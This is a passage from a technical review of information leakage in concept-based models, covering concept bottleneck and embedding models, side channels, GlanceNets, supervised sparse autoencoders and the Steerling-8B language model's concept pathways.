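Weak concept supervision is the most obvious cause of leakage. Leakage fell as the weight on the concept loss, $\lambda$, rose, but it levelled off above zero. Beyond a $\lambda$ of about 10, the models often learned the task poorly or leaked more again. Concept scores also leak when they can carry more information than the concept requires. Logits leaked more than probabilities, and raising $\lambda$ reduced their leakage less.

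Missing concepts make leakage more likely, as in the biopsy example. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts, a head given the true values of the rest reached 66% to 84% accuracy, compared with almost 100% for the full sets. Leakage was higher with the reduced sets in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

The fourth cause is a head too simple for the task. If the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, no linear head can compute it from the true concept values, so joint training changes the concept scores until a linear head can. Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons of this kind. People often choose a linear head because its weights are easy to read, but this makes the concept scores harder to trust.

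In concept embedding models, the encoder produces two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and the head receives a blend of the two weighted by the concept's score. The vectors can hold much more information than a single score, and because the concept loss applies only to the score, that information can be almost anything. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, removing up to 90% of the concepts barely changed these models' accuracy. Stronger concept supervision increased the information that each vector held about other concepts, the opposite of its effect in ordinary concept bottleneck models.

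Interventions often improve these models' answers, but that is weak evidence that the concepts are free of leaked information. An intervention selects one of two vectors that the encoder has already computed from the image, including any extra information in that vector. Parisini and colleagues found that in two of five datasets, the vector for the true concept value was more informative about the answer than the other vector. Choosing the correct value can therefore improve the answer partly by letting more leaked information through.

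### A free channel beside the concepts

If the head needs information that no concept covers, a model can provide it explicitly. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Havasi and colleagues did this in 2022 by keeping hard concepts and adding a hard side channel to learn the missing information. They also predicted the concepts one after another, so that each prediction could depend on the earlier ones.

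In the biopsy example, a free channel could record whether the cancer has spread. The grade score could then be exactly 0 or 1, and the head would recommend the drug if either the score or the channel was 1. The pathologist's correction would no longer do any damage.

But the usual objective does not limit the side channel to information the concepts lack. The channel could store the final recommendation, and the head could then ignore the grade. The concept scores would still be accurate and appear on the screen, but they would not affect the decision. Sun and colleagues, citing Havasi and colleagues, report that side channels make hard models more accurate but weaken interpretability and intervention. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model that relies too heavily on the channel is equivalent to one with no concept supervision.

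### The case that some leakage is useful

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so eliminating leakage makes a model less accurate, and few people will use an inaccurate model, however clear its explanations are.

His definition of benign leakage divides the representation into a concept part $\bar C$, which interventions change, and a residual part $R$. With a single concept $C$, input $X$ and answer $Y$, the two conditions are

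$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C), \qquad I(Y;\bar C\mid R)\approx I(Y;C).$$

Sufficiency requires the residual to supply all the relevant information that the concept lacks. Localisation requires the concept part to remain as informative as the true concept, even when the residual is already known.

The conditions rule out idle concepts but still allow a form of leakage. Suppose four species are equally common, one for each combination of wing colour (black or white) and beak length (long or short), and only wing colour is labelled. Both conditions then require one bit.

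| Contents of the residual | Sufficiency | Localisation | Result of changing the wing colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak length | 1 bit | 1 bit | Only the wings change |
| Beak length and wing colour | 1 bit | 0 bits | Possibly nothing |
| Beak length, reversed for black wings | 1 bit | 1 bit | The wings and the beak both change |

The reversed code is another form of Szabó and colleagues' mirrored viewpoint. It meets both conditions but gives the wrong answer to "What species would this be if its wings were black?"

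To remedy this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term, $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$, which is the error in the answer after every concept is set to its true value. He proves that minimising it gives sufficiency, assuming that interventions affect only the concept part and that the head is flexible enough. All three residual codes in the table reach the minimum, so the term doesn't guarantee localisation. He suggests that localisation appears anyway because neural networks tend towards simple solutions, and using the concept where it already is is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. Encoder mistakes probably help too, because if the encoder gets the wings wrong in both parts of the code, the head can improve its answer by using the corrected value.

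The experiments support his explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts and trained a hybrid model with 500 free activations beside them. With the ordinary joint loss, interventions on this model did almost nothing. With a strong weight on $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$, they worked well:

| | Independent model | Hybrid model with $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
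| Concept score (ROC-AUC) | 93.9% | 93.7% |

In another experiment he used no concept loss. During training he overwrote 22 neurons of an ordinary network with the true concept values and penalised errors in the answer. Without the overwriting, the neurons then predicted their concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 80.8%, where 50% is chance. This is good evidence that $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ encourages localisation in practice.

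He also compared which inputs the heads rely on by listing, for each species, the five largest weights in the hybrid model and in the independent model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, close to the 4.5 for two independent models trained with different random seeds. Without $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$, only 2.0 matched.

The top five weights are a poor measure of the free channel's total influence. Concept scores are at most 1, so five weights of 2 can add at most 10 to a species' score. Five hundred free activations of size 1, with weights of 0.1, can add 50. The accuracy figures suggest that the channel matters a lot, since the hybrid model must be right on at least a quarter of the test images where the independent model is wrong. For those images, the named concepts may explain little of why the answer is correct.

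Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete. The second claim is true of explaining why a bird belongs to its species, but not of explaining why the model gave its answer. A hard model's answer depends only on the concept values it displays, so those values and the head fully explain the answer, even when it is wrong.

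Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about incomplete concepts. They consider a task unsuitable for a concept-based approach with a given dataset if better labels aren't available, and they are most concerned about medicine and other high-risk uses. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make interventions much less effective when the test data differ from the training data, and that it may help models exploit accidental correlations. He treats the second point as a problem of neural networks in general and doesn't try to refute it.

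The case for the hybrid model is strong for someone who wants an accurate model that accepts expert hints. It is much weaker for someone who has to justify a decision to a patient, because the model's free activations have no names.

### Concept models that aim for identifiable concepts

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) keep the residual but prevent the head from using it. Their model is a VAE whose concept codes predict the answer and help reconstruct the input, while its "opaque" codes only help with reconstruction. Labels on the interpretable factors guide the concept codes.

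With this design, the concept codes don't have to store the whole image for reconstruction. But if the answer depends on an unlabelled factor, training still pushes the codes to carry it, because the head can get that factor only through them, as in the biopsy example.

The protection against leakage depends on alignment, meaning that each concept code follows one true factor and changes with it in a consistent direction. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) explains that concept labels encourage alignment on data like the training data. For unfamiliar data, GlanceNets add a filter that flags an input if the model reconstructs it badly or if its code lies outside the regions of all known classes. The filter lets the model avoid relying on concepts that may be wrong, but it doesn't correct them.

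To say "encourage" is to claim less than a proof would establish. The argument draws on Locatello and colleagues' experiments with a few labels, and Shu and colleagues showed that even when a factor is labelled, changing its code can also change other factors. The identifiable VAE theorem might give a stronger guarantee, with the answer, here the bird species, as the auxiliary variable. If the factors are Gaussian and their means and variances both vary with species, 200 species would be enough for up to 99 factors. But even unlabelled factors such as the background would have to vary in this way, and the theorem requires continuous factors, which yes-or-no concepts are not.

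GlanceNets have two further limitations, according to the 2023 paper. They need a moderate number of labels, and they align their codes with the factors that generate the data, which may not match the words people use. Someone who calls a bird "large" may be combining its length, weight and posture. If concepts overlap in this way, a model that separates the underlying factors won't have a single code for each word.

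### Labelled and free features in language models

The activations inside a language model have no named parts. A sparse autoencoder converts them into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and reconstructs the activations from that list. To keep few features active, it either penalises their total size or keeps only the $K$ largest. *Position* (2025), a paper on discovering unknown concepts with sparse autoencoders, calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

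Most sparse autoencoders learn all their features without labels. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) also trains supervised ones, using an extra loss to tie features to known concepts such as "the subject of the sentence is *actor*". The paper measures feature quality as the probability that a feature is more active when its concept is present than when it is absent. Supervised features scored higher than unsupervised ones, as expected given their training.

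This measure doesn't detect leakage. Suppose a feature equals 1 when its concept is present, plus 0.5 when an unrelated attribute is present, and each is present half the time. The feature is then at least 1 whenever the concept is present and at most 0.5 otherwise, so the quality score is perfect. But 20% of the feature's variance comes from the unrelated attribute.

*Concept-SAE* (2025) combines labelled and free features explicitly. A supervised module reconstructs part of the activations $h$ from named concepts, and a free module learns what is missing by minimising

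$$\lambda_1\lVert \hat h_{\text{free}} + \hat h_{\text{concept}} - h\rVert^2 + \lambda_2\lVert z_{\text{free}}\rVert_1,$$

where $z_{\text{free}}$ are the free features and $\hat h_{\text{free}}$ is the reconstruction from them. The penalty on the size of $z_{\text{free}}$ works like Gabbay and colleagues' limit on the residual code. It has the same weakness if the concept module can still change during this stage, since unlabelled information can then move there. The example reconstructions use features from ResNet, an image model. Comparing them with and without the free module can show how much the concepts miss, but not whether the concept features are clean.

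The company Guide Labs built the separation of labelled and unlabelled factors into its language model Steerling-8B from the start. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes three pathways that together make up the model's embeddings: about 33,000 known concepts learned with supervision, about 100,000 concepts the model learns without supervision, and a residual for whatever remains. Guide Labs argues that disentangling an ordinary model after training involves an ambiguity that only strong assumptions can resolve.

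That argument is consistent with the impossibility results for unlabelled data, but it also applies to Steerling's discovered concepts, which have no labels. Building them in during training doesn't by itself make them identifiable. The company's sample of 50 discovered concepts can show that some of them make sense to people, but not that the known concepts contain nothing beyond their labelled meaning.

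Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes the concept module as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". This is accurate only if the model's output doesn't depend on the residual. As with the hybrid bird classifier, the important number is how much of each prediction comes from the unnamed parts. A simple check would be to remove the residual and measure how much worse the predictions get.

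A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, raises the related worry that the labelled concepts may have no causal effect on what the model writes, though its author is unsure about the details of the design. If the output layer is linear and reads the sum of the three pathways, each possible next word's score splits exactly into a contribution from each pathway, and any concept with a nonzero contribution has an effect. But this split doesn't show what a concept contains. If the feature for "legal text" also responds to formal language in general, its contribution will include the effect of formality, but the explanation will still be just "legal text". Turning the feature up would then make the writing more formal as well as more legal.
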